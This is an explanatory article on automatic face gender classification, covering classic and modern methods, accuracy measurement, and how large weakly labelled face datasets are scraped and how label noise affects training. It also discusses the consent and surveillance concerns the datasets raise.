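# Gender classification from face images: accuracy, and training on large weakly labelled datasets

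## What a face gender classifier does

A face gender classifier takes a photograph of a face and outputs "male" or "female". Researchers don't write rules for telling the two apart, but collect photographs that already have a gender label ("male" or "female") and adjust the classifier until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. They then run it on photographs kept out of training and count how many outputs match the labels.

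In the early 1990s, *SEXNET*, by Golomb, Lawrence and Sejnowski, stated the problem in the form it has kept since. They reduced 90 photographs of faces to 30 by 30 pixels each and used one neural network to compress each photograph's 900 brightness values to 40 numbers. They then trained a second network, SexNet, to turn those 40 numbers into a 1 for a male face and a 0 for a female one. The network misclassified 8.1% of faces on average, and people misclassified 11.6%. *Sex with Support Vector Machines*, a 2000 paper by Moghaddam and Yang, adds that there were five human judges and that the photographs showed 45 men and 45 women. The difference in error rates amounts to about three of the 90 faces, so the safe reading is that the network was about as accurate as people.

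Golomb and colleagues also explained why it is hard to write a rule for the task. A beard or heavy makeup is almost conclusive, but people can judge gender correctly without either, and they sometimes override these cues when others are stronger. The cues also change with fashion.

Accuracy in 2026 depends a good deal on the tool and the photographs. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a general image-and-text model, with no training for the task, on frontal pictures from Adience, a collection of Flickr photographs. The model scored 95.54%, and the best earlier Adience result the paper lists is 97.61%. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared three ready-made classifiers on the same 739 portraits and reported accuracies of 81.46%, 86.74% and 97.04%.

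### One photograph, step by step

*Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) divides gender classification into four steps: finding the face, normalising the image, extracting features and classifying. The 2026 experiment on Adience is a convenient example because each of its steps is simple.

In a photograph of a woman at a party, with her head tilted and other things in the frame, a face detector locates her face and a few landmarks such as the eyes. The detector is a separate trained program. If it finds no face, the classifier can't classify the photograph, so a test that skips such photographs is easier than one that counts them.

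The next step is alignment. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues rotate the picture until the line between the eyes is level, scale it until the eyes are 105 pixels apart, and cut out a square of 224 by 224 pixels around the centre of the landmarks. The result is a tight face crop, only a little more than twice as wide as the distance between the eyes, so it leaves out most of the hair. Other researchers prefer a loose crop, which keeps hair, neck and some background. In *Gender Classification by Deep Learning on Millions of Weakly Labelled Images*, Jia, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2017) trained the same networks on both kinds to compare them.

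The crop is a list of 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each of its 224 × 224 pixels. These numbers are a poor basis for classification because a small change in head position or lighting alters nearly all of them, even when the person is the same. Most systems therefore convert the pixels into features, which are numbers that depend less on head position and lighting and more on the face. SexNet used 40 features, and *Learning to classify gender from four million images* (Jia and Cristianini, 2015) used more than 60,000. The Adience experiment uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to predict which caption belongs to which image. The most accurate version of CLIP converts a face crop into 768 features.

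CLIP turns text into lists of the same length, so the researchers fed it phrases such as "a face photograph of a man" and the same phrase with "woman", then measured how closely the list for the face matched the list for each phrase. The score is the match with "man" minus the match with "woman". If the score is above a threshold, here zero, the program outputs "male". Otherwise it outputs "female". The program would label the woman at the party correctly if she scored −0.03 and incorrectly if she scored +0.01.

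*Age and Gender Estimation from Face and Ocular Smartphone Images via Identity* (2026) uses the same detector, alignment and 11,299 Adience photographs, but a smaller crop of 113 by 113 pixels, and it takes its features from networks first trained to recognise individual people. The best of these networks, after further training on gender labels from Adience, reached 88.1%. The two systems' results differ by more than seven points.

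### Score, margin and correction

The simplest way to get from features to a score is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features of one face, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is the constant, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. A high value of a feature counts towards "male" if its weight is positive and towards "female" if its weight is negative. The CLIP score above has this form. Its weights are the numbers for the "man" phrase minus the numbers for the "woman" phrase, so they come from text and not from labelled faces.

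According to Moghaddam and Yang, the sign of f(x) gives the class, and its size can usually measure certainty. Each face is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the points that score exactly zero form a flat boundary. The margin is the distance from this boundary to the nearest training faces on either side. Many boundaries may separate the same training faces without error, and a support vector machine (SVM) picks the one with the widest margin. The reasoning is that a new face, slightly different from the training faces, is then less likely to fall on the wrong side.

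When no flat boundary separates the faces well, an SVM can use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two faces are, to curve the boundary. On thumbnails of 21 by 12 pixels, Moghaddam and Yang got the error down to 3.38% with a curved boundary. Their plain linear classifier erred on 58.95%, worse than a coin flip. Fisher's linear discriminant, an older method whose boundary is also flat, erred on only 13.03% of the same thumbnails, so flatness cannot account for most of the linear classifier's failure. Its high error rate is therefore weaker evidence that the task is hard than Moghaddam and Yang took it to be.

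A classifier's weights usually come from many small corrections, an idea older than SexNet. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher trains a perceptron, an early learning machine, to tell men from women. He projects slides of faces and works two switches, one marked "man / woman" and the other "wrong / right". The machine classifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his shaggy hair, and the researcher sets the second switch to "wrong". That feedback changes how the machine weighs its inputs.

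A modern version of the procedure fits in a few lines. Write y = +1 for a face whose label is "male" and y = −1 for "female". The product y · f(x) is then positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and it is large when the classifier is right with room to spare. (This product is also called a margin, the margin of a single example.) The perceptron rule changes the weights only after a wrong answer. Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and colleagues, in *Pegasos*, set a stricter condition, and correct the weights whenever the product is below 1, which includes faces that the classifier got right but only narrowly. In its basic form, which leaves out the constant b, the algorithm draws one training example at random at step t and does the following:

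- if y · f(x) is 1 or more, it only shrinks the weights slightly: w ← (1 − 1/t) w
- if y · f(x) is below 1, it shrinks them and also adds a small multiple of the example: w ← (1 − 1/t) w + (1/(λt)) y x

The user chooses the constant λ, which sets how strongly the procedure favours small weights. Later examples move the weights less than early ones because of the t in the denominators.

In a toy case with two features, the weights are 0.5 and −0.2. A face with features 1 and 2 therefore scores 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If its label is "male", the classifier is right, but the product of label and score is only 0.1, so the procedure still corrects the weights. With λ = 0.01, at the thousandth step, it adds 0.1 times the features, and the shrinking is negligible. The weights become 0.6 and 0, and the same face now scores 0.6. If the label had been "female", the weights would have become 0.4 and −0.4,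 and the score −0.4. The procedure treats every label as correct, so a wrong label changes the weights as much as a right one.

Each correction uses a single example, and the number of steps needed for a given precision does not grow with the size of the training set. This makes the method practical for very large collections, and Jia and Cristianini used it to train linear classifiers on four million images. Their variant, *C-Pegasos*, limits the correction when the classifier's output disagrees with the label by a very large margin, because the label may be wrong.

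### What the label can mean

The label "male" or "female" on a photograph can mean the sex on the person's birth certificate or passport, the gender the person reports, the gender that human viewers assign to the person in the photograph (perceived gender), or the gender that usually goes with the person's first name. For most people all four agree, so a classifier trained on one does tolerably well on the others. For some people they differ, and the same output can be right by one label and wrong by another.

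Quaresmini and Zanotti distinguish between sex, gender identity and gender expression, which is how a person presents through things like hair and makeup. They point out that companies selling face gender classifiers typically do not document whether the output refers to sex or to gender identity.

Nearly all datasets use two classes and record perceived gender, or something that stands in for it. CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, has a yes-or-no attribute called "Male", which according to *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) reflects how outsiders classified people from their appearance. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), annotators chose between "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" and "unknown". They could choose one of the first two even when the face was not visible, so they must sometimes have relied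 on clothing or setting. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), AI models sorted image regions into "male", "female", "mixed" and "unclear". Jia and colleagues typed male and female names into search engines and labelled each face in the results with the gender of the name. This is a weak label, meaning one that no person has checked.

Researchers do not always describe their own labels accurately. *MiVOLO* (Kuprashevich and Tolstykh, 2023) defines gender recognition as estimating biological sex from a photo, but the labels in its test set record perceived gender. Ten paid or volunteer viewers on a crowdsourcing platform judged each person, the majority vote became the label, and the researchers discarded every case in which fewer than 75% agreed. A classifier that scored 100% on this set would match the crowd's judgment of people whose gender seemed clear to most viewers,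 and it would estimate their sex exactly as accurately as the crowd did. SexNet's labels must have been at least partly of another kind, since five viewers could hardly have been wrong about 11.6% of the faces if their own impressions had been the standard.

The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found that papers accompanying face datasets rarely explain their choice of gender categories. Critics question whether gender labels are an appropriate target for classification at all, especially for transgender and non-binary people.

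### Accuracy, overall and per class

Accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the program's output matches the label. Per-class accuracy consists of two numbers, the share of women the program classifies as female and the share of men it classifies as male. People quote the overall accuracy, but it can be badly misleading on an unbalanced test set.

A classifier's overall accuracy can depend on the mix of men and women in the test set. If 77 of 100 faces are male, a program that ignores the photograph and always outputs "male" scores 77%. Its per-class accuracy, 100% for men and 0% for women, makes the problem obvious, but less extreme cases are harder to spot. A classifier that is right about 99% of men and 80% of women scores 94.6% on this set, 89.5% on a set with equal numbers of men and women, and 84.4% on a set with 77 women in 100.

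Face gender classifiers often have different error rates for men and women. All eight that Moghaddam and Yang tested erred more often on women, and the best one misclassified 4.79% of women and 2.05% of men. Moghaddam and Yang thought this was probably because female faces have fewer prominent features. But their collection also had more men (1,044) than women (711), and the choice of decision threshold can cause part of such a gap.

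In the Adience experiment, Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues ran CLIP on whole faces and on crops that showed only the eyes. They first set the threshold at zero, then moved it to the value that gave the best average of the two per-class accuracies on separate training photographs. The last column of the table is calculated by applying the same per-class figures to a test set in which 77% of the faces are male.

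| Crop and threshold | Men | Women | All (Adience) | All, if 77% were men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face, zero | 97.55% | 93.71% | 95.54% | 96.7% |
| Whole face, moved | 95.58% | 96.08% | 95.87% | 95.7% |
| Eyes only, zero | 98.80% | 54.86% | 75.57% | 88.7% |
| Eyes only, moved | 82.50% | 87.64% | 85.29% | 83.7% |

For whole faces, moving the threshold corrects the labels on roughly 140 of the 5,946 photographs of women and introduces errors on roughly 105 of the 5,353 photographs of men. The effect is much larger for eye crops. At a threshold of zero, the program labels almost half the women as men, and moving the threshold corrects most of these errors without changing the features or weights. This raises overall accuracy by almost ten points on Adience, where the classes are nearly equal, but would lower it by five points on a set with 77% men. A researcher who looked only at overall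 accuracy on that set would therefore keep the threshold of zero, which mislabels almost half the women.

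## Collecting and labelling millions of face images automatically

Moghaddam and Yang used 1,755 faces, which one person could label in an afternoon. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), layered models that learn their own image features from training examples, need far more. A CNN has so many weights that with too few photographs it overfits, learning peculiarities of the training faces that don't carry over to new ones. Jia and colleagues therefore wanted millions of photographs, and wrote that labelling by hand at this scale was "not an option".

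Labelling millions of faces by hand is slow and expensive. At three seconds per face, one person would need about 4,200 hours to label five million faces, or roughly two years of full-time work. Collecting ten opinions on each face would take twenty years. Online workers can share the labelling, but Ng and Winkler, in *A Data-Driven Approach to Cleaning Large Face Datasets*, point out that researchers then have to devise checks against workers who ignore the instructions to get paid sooner, and that the results may still disappoint. Public face datasets rarely exceeded tens of thousands of images, according to Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool in *IMDB-WIKI*. FaceTracer had 15,000, which researchers had found with an ordinary search engine and labelled themselves. Cherniavsky, Laptev and colleagues took training images from it for a classifier of facial attributes.

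### The Bristol procedure

Jia and Cristianini, at the University of Bristol, automatically collected and labelled the four million images used to train their classifier. Their later paper with Lansdall-Welfare follows the same procedure and gives the count at each stage.

The researchers compiled 150,000 male and 150,000 female names from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), which lists people in film and television. They give "John" and "Mary" as examples, but most entries were presumably full names, since 150,000 different first names for each gender is implausible. They searched for every name on image search engines and downloaded 6,727,509 images, about 22 per name. They labelled each image with the gender of the name used to find it.

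Many of these images contain no usable face. A search for an actor can return a film poster, a book cover or a street with the same name. The researchers first used the Viola–Jones detector, an older program that finds faces by looking for typical contrasts in brightness between neighbouring patches of an image. A second program then searched each detected face for landmarks, and the researchers dropped images where it found none. This removes false detections, such as a pattern on a curtain. They were left with 4,227,792 faces.

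For a later experiment, they ran a newer detector on the same 6.7 million images and got 5,286,130 faces. They also ran both filters on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test collection. Every photograph in LFW shows a face, so any rejection is a mistake.

| Images | Viola–Jones and landmark check | Newer detector |
|---|---|---|
| 6,727,509 from web searches | 4,227,792 faces (63%) | 5,286,130 faces (79%) |
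| 13,233 from LFW | 10,147 faces (77%) | 13,061 faces (99%) |

The older filter rejected nearly a quarter of LFW, and the newer one rejected 172 photographs. The older filter kept 78% as many faces as the newer one on LFW and 80% as many on the web images. Because these ratios are so close, most of the additional million web faces are probably real faces that the older filter missed. The newer detector may not account for the whole increase, though, because the researchers also dropped the landmark requirement, at least for the test photographs.

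Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2016), in *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image*, found that landmark programs failed on about 5% of the photographs in an age-guessing contest. Their own method, which runs the detector on rotated copies of the picture and keeps the best match, failed on about 1%. They add that landmark failures are hard to recognise, so a landmark check can also accept a badly cropped face. The older filter removes mostly difficult faces, which leaves few of them for training a classifier.

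The last step is to keep the training images separate from the test set, LFW. LFW consists largely of photographs of public figures, so a search for an actor's name may return a photograph that is also in the test set. A network trained on that photograph and its label can classify it correctly because it has memorised it. Jia and colleagues therefore compared images pixel by pixel to find near-copies, and used the query names to keep the same person from appearing in both sets. A name check can't catch a test person who appears in the background of somebody else's picture, but such cases are probably rare.

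### When the face belongs to someone else

The procedure does not check that the face belongs to the person whose name the researchers searched for. A search for an actor also returns pictures of his wife and co-stars, and if the detector picks out a woman's face, the training set will include a woman labelled "male".

FaceScrub, a dataset that Ng and Winkler built with nearly the same method, gives an idea of how often this happens. They collected the names and genders of 695 public figures from IMDb and similar sites, ran an image search on each name and applied the Viola–Jones face detector. They then picked ten men and ten women at random and checked all 5,791 of their detections by hand. Of these, 794 (13.7%) showed somebody else or no face.

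The share of wrong gender labels must be lower, because the other person is often of the same gender. If half of the 794 were of the other gender, about 7% of the labels would be wrong. The Bristol error rate could be lower than this because Jia and colleagues had only about 22 images per name, and the first search results are usually the best. Ng and Winkler had about 250 faces per person, so they went much further down the results. The Bristol rate could also be higher, because many of the 300,000 people on the list must be obscure, and a search for an obscure name mostly finds namesakes. This matters less for gender than it would for face recognition, since a different Mary Smith is still very likely a woman. A rough guess for the Bristol labels is an error rate between a few per cent and ten per cent.

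### Celebrity profiles

Pictures from a person's own profile page should be more reliably labelled than pictures from search results. To build the IMDB-WIKI dataset, Rothe and colleagues took IMDb's list of the 100,000 most popular actors and used a program to copy each actor's name, date of birth, gender and pictures. They did the same for profile pictures on Wikipedia. After dropping pictures without a date, they had 460,723 images of 20,284 people from IMDb and 62,328 images from Wikipedia, 523,051 in total.

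Rothe and colleagues wanted age labels, and got gender labels without extra work. An age label is correct only if the face, the date of birth and the date of the photograph are all correct, and they say they can't guarantee that it is, partly because some pictures are film stills and a film can take a long time to produce. A gender label doesn't depend on dates, but the face still has to be the right one. They assumed that if a picture contains a single face, it is the actor's. They used a picture with several faces only if the detector's second-best match was weak.

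Franc and Cech, in *Learning CNNs for face recognition from weakly annotated images*, tested the assumption that the only face in an actor's IMDb picture is the actor's. They ran a commercial detector on the IMDb pictures and found no face in 13% of them, one face in 41% and several in 46%. An annotator then compared 480 of the single-face pictures with Google search results for the actor's name. In 103 of them (21%), the face was not the actor's.

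This result is worse than FaceScrub's, although the pictures came from the actors' own pages. One reason is that a detector can miss the actor, for example because he has turned away, and find only the person next to him. The picture then passes the single-face rule. Franc and Cech spread their sample evenly over both genders and all ages from 16 to 75. Ages with few pictures therefore count for much more in the sample than in IMDB-WIKI, so 21% is not the error rate of the whole dataset. As with FaceScrub, only some of the wrong faces lead to a wrong gender label.

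CelebA avoids this problem because its "Male" attribute is based on the impressions of outsiders who looked at the pictures, so it doesn't matter whose page a picture came from. The drawback is that people had to do this labelling by hand.

### First names and social media accounts

A researcher who has a photograph and a name, but no profile, can look up the first name in a gender service. These services compile names and genders from many social media profiles and return a gender with a confidence value. A first name usually indicates a person's gender, but the gender it indicates can depend on the country. Andrea, for example, is typically a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany.

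*Women Are Seen More than Heard in Online Newspapers* (Jia, Lansdall-Welfare and colleagues, 2016) measured how often software assigns the wrong gender to people named in news articles. The software guessed a gender at each mention of a person and took the majority. The researchers checked 1,000 of the extracted names by hand. They found that 95.6% were names of people, and that the software had assigned the correct gender to 97.1% of those. The 2.9% error is much smaller than the share of wrong faces in FaceScrub or in Franc and Cech's sample, so most labelling errors probably arise when a label passes from a name to a picture and from the picture to a face. But these were people in English-language news, and the researchers warn that their software recognised names less well than usual in one outlet, *The Hindu*. A collection of names from all over the world would probably have more errors.

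Social media accounts are a weaker source. Semedo, Magalhães and Martins (2018) note in *Inferring User Gender from User Generated Visual Content* that some users choose a picture of an idol, a celebrity or a friend as their profile photograph. In those cases, a gender label taken from the account matches the face only by chance.

Even people who study an account can't always tell its owner's gender. Semedo and colleagues randomly selected 450 Instagram accounts with at least twelve pictures. Workers made three judgments of each account, based on twelve pictures and the user's biography. The researchers removed accounts that didn't belong to an individual, accounts on which no two workers agreed, and accounts on which the workers agreed that they couldn't tell, which left 273. Some of the 177 removed accounts were no doubt shops or fan pages, so their 39% share is not an error rate. But a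 program that takes one face from each account would have given many of them a gender label anyway.

Chen, Hsu and Liao tried to avoid the problem by taking photographs from user groups with a common theme instead of from single accounts. They used a vote across several kinds of image features to remove photographs that didn't seem to fit. This relies on most photographs in a group matching its theme.

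### Labels from another classifier

An existing face classifier can be used to label other kinds of data. In *From Face to Gait*, Catruna, Cosma and Radoi (2021) wanted to classify people's gender by the way they walk, which works at a distance and with the face turned away. Because labelled videos of walking people are scarce but labelled faces are plentiful, they ran a face classifier trained on IMDB-WIKI on the frames of videos showing 226 people walking towards a camera. They gave more weight to frames in which the face was larger and used the combined result as the gender label for the whole video.

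A second program reduced each person to 17 joints, such as knees and shoulders, and the researchers rescaled the figures to remove differences in height and build. They trained a network on the movements of these joints alone. They also labelled all 226 people by hand to compare those labels with the face classifier's. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most members of a class and seldom puts others into it. The gait network scored 92.0 with the hand-made labels and 90.7 with the face classifier's labels, and the face classifier scored 91.0. Scores varied by about two points between repeated runs, so using the automatic labels lowered the gait network's score little or not at all in this experiment.

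The face classifier tended to fail, however, when the person wore a hat or glasses or when the picture was blurred. The gait network could classify some of these people correctly because its input didn't show the hats. If Catruna and colleagues had trained a second face classifier on the same labels, it could have learned to repeat the mistakes, because their causes would have been visible in its training pictures. Labels from a classifier are therefore safest when the model trained on them uses different information from the classifier.

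Front views were also the easy case, because a face classifier has no usable image of people who walk sideways or away from the camera. On a second dataset, with 124 people filmed from eleven angles, the researchers started with hand-made labels for the front views and copied them to videos in which the gait looked similar. On average, 86.5% of the copied labels were correct. If the front-view labels had also come from a face classifier, its errors would have led to more wrong labels.

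### Ten votes per image

Kuprashevich and Tolstykh, of the company SaluteDevices, used the more expensive method of labelling by hand. Their LAGENDA training set has about 500,000 images, mostly from the company's own production systems. They labelled it in the same way as their test set, with ten crowd votes on each person. This took about five million judgments of gender, almost enough to label every face in the larger Bristol set once. Labelling by hand at that scale was therefore possible, but the researchers used the extra votes to make the labels more accurate instead of labelling more images.

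The researchers also had to guard against dishonest workers. They required workers to complete training and an exam, and added to every batch of six pictures a seventh showing someone whose age they knew. They banned anyone who came within three years of the true age on fewer than 20% of these control pictures. This threshold is low, but its purpose was to keep out bots and cheats. The control pictures tested only guesses of age, so they could improve the gender labels only indirectly, by removing workers who clicked through the ages at random and were probably careless about gender too.

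On the control pictures, the combined votes gave the correct gender 99.72% of the time. At that rate, a set of 500,000 would contain about 1,400 wrong labels. If 5% of the 5.3 million Bristol labels were wrong, that set would contain more than 260,000 wrong labels. But LAGENDA's accuracy comes partly from the 75% agreement rule, which also applied here and required at least eight of ten votes to agree. This rule kept people whose gender is hard to judge from a picture out of the training set.

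In *Beyond Specialization*, Kuprashevich, Alekseenko and Tolstykh (2024) extended the set by about 40% to 807,694 samples, 390,730 male and 416,964 female. Most of the new images again came from production systems, and others came from open collections such as LAION-5B, a very large set of web images. The researchers chose mainly images on which their earlier model had made large errors, and they added people over 70 because they had too few. Doing the same with weak labels is hard. If a good model disagrees with the gender of the name used in the search, the most likely explanation is often that the picture shows somebody else, so selecting the model's worst errors would mainly turn up wrong labels.

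The company doesn't release the training set, so outsiders can try a model trained on it but can't inspect the labels. Cost may matter less in future. Kuprashevich and colleagues suggest that large image-and-text models could label new data or filter old datasets, because a slow and expensive model is acceptable when it has to process each picture only once.

### Actors, age and consent

The Bristol set, FaceScrub and IMDB-WIKI all start from IMDb or similar sites, so they mostly show people who appear on screen. Actors have professional hair and makeup, and often professional photographs, which can make their age hard to judge. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh showed workers a 2015 picture of the actress Marcia Cross, whose age they give as 53, and the 43 guesses were wrong by 16 years on average. The same grooming probably makes gender easier to see in a celebrity photograph than in a snapshot,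 and a classifier trained on these sets has fewer snapshots to learn from.

Other sources have different biases. MORPH, an age dataset of 55,000 faces, consists of pictures of criminal suspects, and Franc and Cech note that the suspects' apparent ages differ from those of the general population. Old people are scarce in most collections, including the first version of the LAGENDA training set. Collecting more images from the same source, such as by searching for another 100,000 actors' names, doesn't correct its biases.

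Researchers who use the automatic methods also do not ask the people in the pictures for permission. Rothe and colleagues offer IMDB-WIKI for academic research only, state that the copyright belongs to the original owners, and promise to remove an image if its owner objects. The owner of a photograph is usually the photographer or a studio, so the promise does not clearly cover the person pictured. Removing an image also does not affect copies that other researchers have already downloaded, or the gender classifier that Rothe and colleagues provide on the same page.

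Semedo and colleagues collected 738,540 images from 56,678 Instagram accounts. The accounts were public, but it is harder to argue that their owners chose a public life than that actors did. Catruna and colleagues go further and suggest that their method could label people in surveillance video without human involvement, in which case anyone who walks past a camera could become training data. Kuprashevich and colleagues tested their models on 104 photographs they had collected from Instagram and other social networks. They say they can't publish the photographs because they don't own them.

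## How wrong training labels affect the classifier

Perhaps 5% of the Bristol labels are wrong, and possibly 10%. The best network that Jia and colleagues trained on tight crops of the first 4.2 million faces misclassified only 1.75% of its test photographs. A classifier can be more accurate than its labels because it has to give similar faces similar scores, so the labels of similar faces work like votes. For example, if five women who look much alike each have an independent 10% chance of being mislabelled, the majority label is right 99.1% of the time.

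### Random errors

Let h be the probability that a person with a given face is female. It is close to 0 or 1 for most faces and near one half for faces that are hard to judge. Let a be the flip rate for women, meaning the share of women whose label is "male", and b the flip rate for men. A face can get the label "female" because it belongs to a woman with a correct label, which has probability (1 − a)h, or because it belongs to a man with a wrong one, which has probability b(1 − h). Together:

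P(label is "female") = (1 − a)h + b(1 − h) = (1 − a − b)h + b

A classifier trained on plenty of these labels learns this probability instead of h, and outputs "female" when it is above one half. If a and b are equal, a face with h = 0.5 still has a probability of one half, since (1 − 2a)/2 + a = 1/2. With 10% of labels wrong in each direction, h = 0.9 becomes 0.82 and h = 0.3 becomes 0.34. As long as the flip rate is below one half, all other values move towards one half without crossing it.

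The classifier needs more data when some labels are wrong. Suppose that 55% of people with a certain kind of face are women. With clean labels, the classifier has to detect an excess of five percentage points over one half. With a flip rate of 10%, the excess is only four points. The random fluctuation in a share counted over n faces is about the same in both cases, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Detecting an excess 0.8 times as large therefore takes 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as many faces. In general, n labels with flip rate a carry roughly as much information as (1 − 2a)²n clean ones.

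| Wrong labels | Value of one label | 4,227,792 labels count as |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 3.4 million |
| 10% | 0.64 | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 0.36 | 1.5 million |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.17 million |

This rule holds where the classes overlap. For a face that is almost certainly female, noise raises the number of labels needed by a larger factor, because one clean label is nearly conclusive and it takes several noisy ones to provide the same certainty. But these faces are easy to classify, and a large training set has plenty of them.

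Unequal flip rates, however, shift the classifier's decision point. If a = 0.15 and b = 0.05, the probability of a "female" label is 0.80h + 0.05, which reaches one half at h = 0.45/0.80, or about 0.56. The classifier then outputs "male" for faces with h between 0.50 and 0.56, although most of them belong to women. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the classifier only learns the wrong decision point more precisely. A researcher who has estimated both flip rates from a hand-checked sample can correct the error by outputting "female" whenever the learned probability is above 0.45.

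*Unsupervised Facial Biometric Data Filtering for Age and Gender Estimation* (Bešenić, Ahlberg and Pandžić, 2019) trained a small network on 80% of 452,261 IMDb images and kept the other 20% for validation. The network matched at most 77.09% of the validation labels, which nobody had checked. It was 96.06% accurate on LFW, where people had verified the labels. If it was equally accurate on both collections, about 21% of the IMDb labels were wrong. The true share may be somewhat lower, because film stills are probably harder to classify than the news photographs in LFW.

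Franc and Cech deliberately added IMDb faces with random labels to a set of 67,832 correctly labelled faces. They repeated this with more and more random labels, training a new network from scratch each time. The gender error started at about 5% and stayed below 8.5%, even when the random labels outnumbered the correct ones. They think the errors caused by random labels average out during training.

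The random labels still made their training set less informative. If a share r of all labels is random, half of these are right by chance, so the flip rate is r/2 and each label is worth (1 − r)² clean ones. Adding the random labels to n correct ones gives n/(1 − r) labels in total, which together are worth (1 − r)n clean ones. With three random labels for every correct one, the 67,832 correct labels count as about 17,000. The error probably rose slowly because a network trained on a quarter of the data is only moderately worse.

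### Errors tied to appearance

Sanchez, Guis and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Classification with Noisy Labels*, distinguish three models of label noise. In the simplest, every label is equally likely to be wrong. In the second, the chance of error depends on the true class, so one gender may be mislabelled more often than the other. In the most general, it also depends on the image, so it can vary between faces of the same gender. If most labels are wrong for one kind of face, the classifier learns the wrong answer for that kind, however large the training set is.

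For example, an image search for an actress may return thirty pictures of her husband. If he isn't famous enough to be on the list of names, nearly all his pictures will be labelled "female". A network that can tell him apart from other men can then learn to classify him as female, and may make the same mistake with men who look like him. Thirty wrong labels spread across unrelated men would do little damage, because many similar-looking men have correct labels.

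Such repeated errors occur in the IMDb images of the actor Danny DeVito, which Bešenić and colleagues sorted into groups with a face recognition program. The largest group, with 48% of the images, showed DeVito. The second largest, with 9%, consisted mostly of images that weren't faces. The next groups showed the people most often photographed with him.

The choice of face also depends on appearance. *FP-Age*, a 2021 paper on age estimation, traces many errors in IMDB-WIKI to the face detector, which gave its highest scores to large, frontal, middle-aged faces. When a picture had several faces, the dataset used the one with the highest score. The same errors affect gender labels. In a picture of an elderly actor with a middle-aged woman, the label "male" will often end up on the woman's face. This puts many of the wrong labels on middle-aged faces and leaves fewer elderly faces in the training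 set. Most middle-aged faces must still have correct labels, though, since the detector handles them best.

Flipping labels at random doesn't reproduce these patterns, and Sanchez and colleagues make the same criticism of artificial noise in general. Franc and Cech's result therefore applies only to the mildest kind of noise.

### Memorised errors

A large network that sees the same faces often enough can learn a photograph's wrong label from details that no other photograph shares. The voting argument assumes that the network can't treat each face separately in this way.

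Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, measured the effect of wrong gender labels. They took the 13,233 photographs in LFW, which come with names but no gender labels, and looked up the names in an online gender service. They split the people whose gender the service gave with 100% confidence into three equal parts and used each part in turn as the test set, training on everyone else, including people with ambiguous names. If the service didn't recognise a name, they labelled the person male, because most people in LFW are men.

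They trained a network for 30,000 steps on 128 photographs at a time and averaged its accuracy on men and women. This average peaked at 92.2% during training but had fallen to 88.9% by the end. Accuracy on women dropped from 92.7% to 83.3%, while accuracy on men rose from 91.6% to 94.5%. Mislabelling more women as male than men as female would be expected to cause this shift, but LFW also has far fewer women than men, which could have the same effect. When the researchers left out everyone whose name the service didn't recognise or matched to a gender with less than 90% confidence, accuracy on women still fell, from 93.9% to 89.4%. The average fell much less than before, from 93.8% to 92.8%, so the doubtful labels probably caused most of the original decline, but not all of it.

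The simplest remedy is to stop training early. This requires a small set of hand-checked faces to show when accuracy starts to fall. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz chose the best stopping point using the test photographs, so their 92.2% accuracy is slightly too high.

A larger training set also makes memorising harder. In this experiment the network processed each photograph at least about 290 times. The 16-layer network that Jia and colleagues trained on 4.2 million faces processed each one only about five times, so it had much less opportunity to memorise wrong labels.

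### Limiting the effect of one label

Wrong labels also matter more as training proceeds because they cause a growing share of the corrections. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong at random. At the start, when a classifier is right half the time, wrong labels cause only 10% of the mismatches between its outputs and the labels. Once it is right 98% of the time, they cause 84%. A procedure that learns only from mismatches therefore makes most of its late corrections in response to wrong labels.

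Pegasos corrects its weights after wrong answers and narrowly correct ones, but the correction doesn't grow with the size of the mistake. It is the same whether the product of label and score, y · f(x), is −20 or 0.9. But an easily classified photograph of a woman triggers a correction every time Pegasos selects it if it is labelled "male", and none if it is labelled correctly.

*C-Pegasos*, the Bristol variant of Pegasos, limits corrections from labels that the classifier confidently contradicts. Its documentation describes the rule only in words and compares it to a soft-margin SVM, in which no single training example can contribute more than a fixed amount to the weights. An ordinary Pegasos correction doesn't grow with the margin, so the limit has an effect only if it is smaller than that correction. In the documentation's example, the limit applies only after the first 10,000 training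 examples, which makes sense because a classifier that has barely started training can be confidently wrong.

Jia and Cristianini reached 96.86% accuracy on LFW with an ensemble of linear classifiers, 2.05 points above the previous best result. They say their change to Pegasos makes it more robust, but the improvement also reflects the size of the training set, the number of features and the use of an ensemble, so we can't tell from this result how much the change helped.

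The ramp loss also limits the influence of mislabelled faces. A loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise. Pegasos uses the hinge loss, which is 1 − y · f(x) when y · f(x) is below 1 and zero otherwise, so a mislabelled face far on the wrong side of the boundary for its label has a large penalty. The ramp loss rises in the same way but levels off at a maximum, which caps the penalty for a mislabelled example (Han and Tsang, 2016). Once a face's penalty reaches that maximum, small changes in the weights don't alter it, so the face stops influencing them.

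All such limits reduce the effect of unusual faces as well as wrong labels. If a classifier has learned that short hair means "male", it may confidently classify a woman with a shaved head as male, even though her photograph is correctly labelled. The limit then reduces the photograph's effect on training, although the classifier needs to learn from examples like this.

### Two networks that learn from their disagreements

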